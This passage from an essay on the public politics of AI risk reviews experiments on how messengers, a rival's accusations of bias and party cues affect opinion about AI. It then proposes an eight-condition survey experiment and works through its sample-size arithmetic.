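Most importantly, the experiment measured how a position on AI changes people's opinion of a candidate, while cue theory is about how a politician's party changes people's opinion of AI. To test the theory, the institute could have told respondents the candidate's position and then asked for their own view of state regulation.

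### A scientist or a journalist

In their experiment on AI and the environment, Brodeur and colleagues varied the source of a message while keeping its wording nearly the same. They randomly assigned participants to five groups, four of which read a paragraph while the fifth read nothing. The positive paragraph said that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050. The negative one said that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Each paragraph had two versions, one crediting scientific research and the other a news article.

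Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The group that read nothing gave an average of 8.5. The table shows how far each paragraph moved the rating.

| | Credited to science | Credited to the news |
|---|---|---|
| Positive paragraph | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative paragraph | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Changing the content from positive to negative moved the rating by about 50 points, while changing the messenger moved it by at most 2. The messenger had a statistically significant effect on only one outcome, people's preference for a refrigerator with AI, and that is probably due to chance because so many outcomes were tested. Brodeur and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on home heating, in which the content of the message made a difference but which of four messengers delivered it did not.

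This result doesn't show that messengers never matter. The paragraphs named no scientist or journalist, and both news articles reported research, so readers may have thought they were hearing from scientists either way. Neither messenger belonged to a political party or stood to profit from AI, so the experiment didn't test the comparison that matters most in the dispute over AI risk, between people who sell AI and people who don't. The subject was electricity, which readers may find easier to judge from the facts than the chance of extinction.

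The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect of the messenger on support for policies. The negative paragraph raised support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by 7.6 points on the 200-point scale when it was credited to a scientist. The average increase across both messengers was 5.4 points, which implies an increase of only about 3 points for the news version. Brodeur and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two versions, but a larger experiment might.

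An earlier study, *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024), was better suited to the political question. Mitts and Raviv analysed how the American media cover AI and how political leaders and other elites signal their positions. They then ran a preregistered experiment, with the plan recorded in advance, within a representative national survey. They randomly varied the content and source of a message across three subjects: racial bias in automated decisions, the automation of jobs, and the social effects of language models. They measured support for regulation through people's opinions and something close to real behaviour.

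The abstract describes this design without giving results, so it is useful as a model but not as evidence about messengers. The three subjects came from the news of 2022 and 2023, before most of the public had any reason to connect AI with a political party, and none of them was extinction.

### Attacks on a speaker's political bias

Critics such as Sacks often answer a warning by attacking the person who gave it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested a similar attack on a chatbot. In December 2025 and January 2026, they recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT then tried to change each person's mind in a three-round conversation.

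Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the other party's sources. A stronger version added information about Altman's possible political ties and a photograph of him with a politician from that party, either Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. A control group saw a blank screen.

In the control group, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the stronger notice it fell by 0.86 points, so the notice reduced the chatbot's effect by 28% (the true figure is probably between 16% and 40%). The share of people who completely changed their minds was 34.4% in the control group and 22.1% after the stronger notice. The milder notice reduced the chatbot's effect nearly as much, so the photograph and the details about Altman may have added little.

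Democrats and Republicans reacted similarly, and strong partisans were no more affected than others. People wrote more and argued harder after the stronger notice, so the attack did not make them lose interest in the conversation. A rival who accuses Anthropic of political bias might similarly lead listeners to look for faults in a warning they would otherwise have accepted.

The chatbot kept nearly three-quarters of its effect even after the stronger attack. If a warning raised concern about AI by 0.3 points and an attack reduced that effect by the same proportion, concern would still rise by about 0.2 points. This is only a rough guide, because the speaker was software and the subject was economics. The attack also came before the argument, while a rival usually replies after a warning. The researchers made the accusation in a neutral notice, so participants had no reason to wonder what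 the accuser stood to gain, whereas people who hear Sacks accuse Anthropic can ask that about him.

### Party cues

Researchers know more about party cues on other issues. Ma and Miles (2025) told Americans about an invented free trade agreement and randomly varied which party supported it. People were significantly less favourable to the agreement when their own party opposed it or the other party supported it.

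Party cues may have less effect in ordinary life than in experiments. Skytte (2025), in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, notes that experiments with artificial texts commonly find that people adopt their leaders' positions, but that real news usually includes more information about the policy. When he tested cues from real news, most people barely changed their views. An experiment that presents only a sentence such as "Republicans oppose this" will therefore probably exaggerate how much a party can change opinion on AI.

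The closest comparison for AI is a study by Battiston and colleagues, which used statements from an invented politician with no party. The statements brought people's views closer together. The pessimistic statement had more effect on people who started out positive about AI and automation, and the optimistic one on those who started out negative. Reading any of the statements also made people less likely to choose the most one-sided petitions.

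Cue theory suggests that this might change if the politician had a party label. A Republican who is optimistic about AI might listen to a pessimistic politician with no label but dismiss the same words from a Democrat. Someone could test this cheaply by repeating the experiment with a party label added at random. Jacobson and colleagues point out that early AI policy had no established party cues, so a realistic test would have been hard to run a few years ago, but by September 2026 researchers had real cues to use.

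### The missing experiment

Each of these studies covers part of the question. A full test would give every participant the same warning and randomly vary the speaker, a rival's reply and a party cue.

| What varies | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Dario Amodei, head of an AI company | Yoshua Bengio, university scientist |
| Rival's reply | None | A critic says the speaker is exaggerating |
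| Party cue | A Republican senator, Ted Cruz, shares the concern | Bernie Sanders, who votes with the Democrats, shares the concern |

These choices make eight combinations, and each participant would see one. A control group would read nothing, to show whether the warning has any effect.

Amodei and Bengio both signed the 22-word statement of May 2023, so researchers running the experiment could truthfully attribute it to either man. They would need to give each man's occupation, because many people have not heard of Amodei or Bengio. Slingshot Strategies found that most Americans had little to say about particular AI companies because they didn't know enough to tell the companies apart.

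The rival's reply is harder to write because the same accusation has to fit both speakers. Accusing the speaker of wanting to sell more AI suits Amodei but not Bengio. If researchers used that accusation for Amodei and a different one for Bengio, they could not tell whether a difference in results came from the speaker or the reply. A general accusation of exaggeration fits both, though it is milder than what Amodei usually faces. A larger experiment could add the accusation of self-interest as a third version, only to measure how much it harms company heads.

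If cue theory is right, Republicans should be more concerned after reading about Cruz, and Democrats after reading about Sanders. If only the wording matters, neither the speaker nor the senator should make a difference. Skytte's results suggest putting the warning in a news article of normal length, with some facts about AI, so that readers see the cues alongside other information, as they would in real life.

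Researchers should ask people how likely they think the danger is, how much they trust the speaker and whether they support a specific rule, then offer them a real petition to sign. They should repeat the questions after about two months. In the study by Battiston and colleagues, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared by then.

### How many people it would need

Brodeur and colleagues calculated that they needed 394 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one-fifth of a standard deviation. For a yes-or-no question on which people are evenly split, that is a difference of 10 percentage points. The effect of the speaker's name may well be smaller. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people, because chance errors shrink only with the square root of the sample size.

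The usual formula gives the number directly. Suppose about half of the participants say they are very concerned, and researchers want to detect a difference of 5 points between those who read Amodei's name and those who read Bengio's:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The two 0.5s reflect the even split in opinion, and the 0.05 is the 5-point difference. Two groups of 1,570 make 3,140 people.

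Comparing how concerned people are after reading each speaker's name would show whether the speaker matters to the public as a whole. To learn whether the speaker matters more to one party, researchers have to compare the speaker's effect in each party. Suppose 55% of Democrats are very concerned after reading Bengio's name and 50% after reading Amodei's, while 50% of Republicans are very concerned in both cases. The speaker's effect is 5 points among Democrats and zero among Republicans, so the effect differs by 5 points between the parties.

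Each party makes up half of the sample, which doubles the variance (the square of the typical chance error) in its result. Subtracting one party's result from the other's doubles the variance again, because the difference includes the errors in both. The total sample must therefore be four times as large for the same precision.

| What researchers want to detect | Total number of people |
|---|---|
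| A 5-point difference between the two speakers | 3,140 |
| A 5-point difference between the parties' responses to the speakers | 12,560 |
| A 5-point change in that party difference when a rival replies | 50,240 |

The 12,560 people would be 6,280 Democrats and 6,280 Republicans, so researchers would have to recruit extra people to allow for independents. Each of the eight combinations of speaker, reply and cue would have 1,570 people. Including the reply and the cue doesn't increase the number needed, because each feature divides the same 12,560 people in half.

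Most experiments on AI messages are much smaller than this. Brodeur and colleagues did not look for a difference between parties, and with 2,142 people in five groups, they could not have reliably detected one of 5 points. Battiston and colleagues had 11,418 participants, but only about a third were American. When a study of ordinary size reports that Democrats and Republicans responded alike, it has usually ruled out only a large difference.

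Researchers can reduce the number of participants they need by measuring opinions before the warning as well as after it, as DiGiuseppe and Robison did. If the correlation between people's earlier and later answers is 0.7, adjusting for the earlier answers removes about half of the variance in the later ones, and about 6,400 people would be enough instead of 12,560. However, people who have just stated an opinion may stick to it to seem consistent. Asking the first questions a week or two before the warning would reduce this problem, though some participants would not come back.

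Cost is not a serious obstacle. Brodeur and colleagues paid each participant 75 cents. At that rate, paying 12,560 people would cost about $9,400, plus the recruitment platform's fees and the cost of a second survey. The Future of Life Institute is spending more than 100 times as much on advertisements in North Carolina alone.
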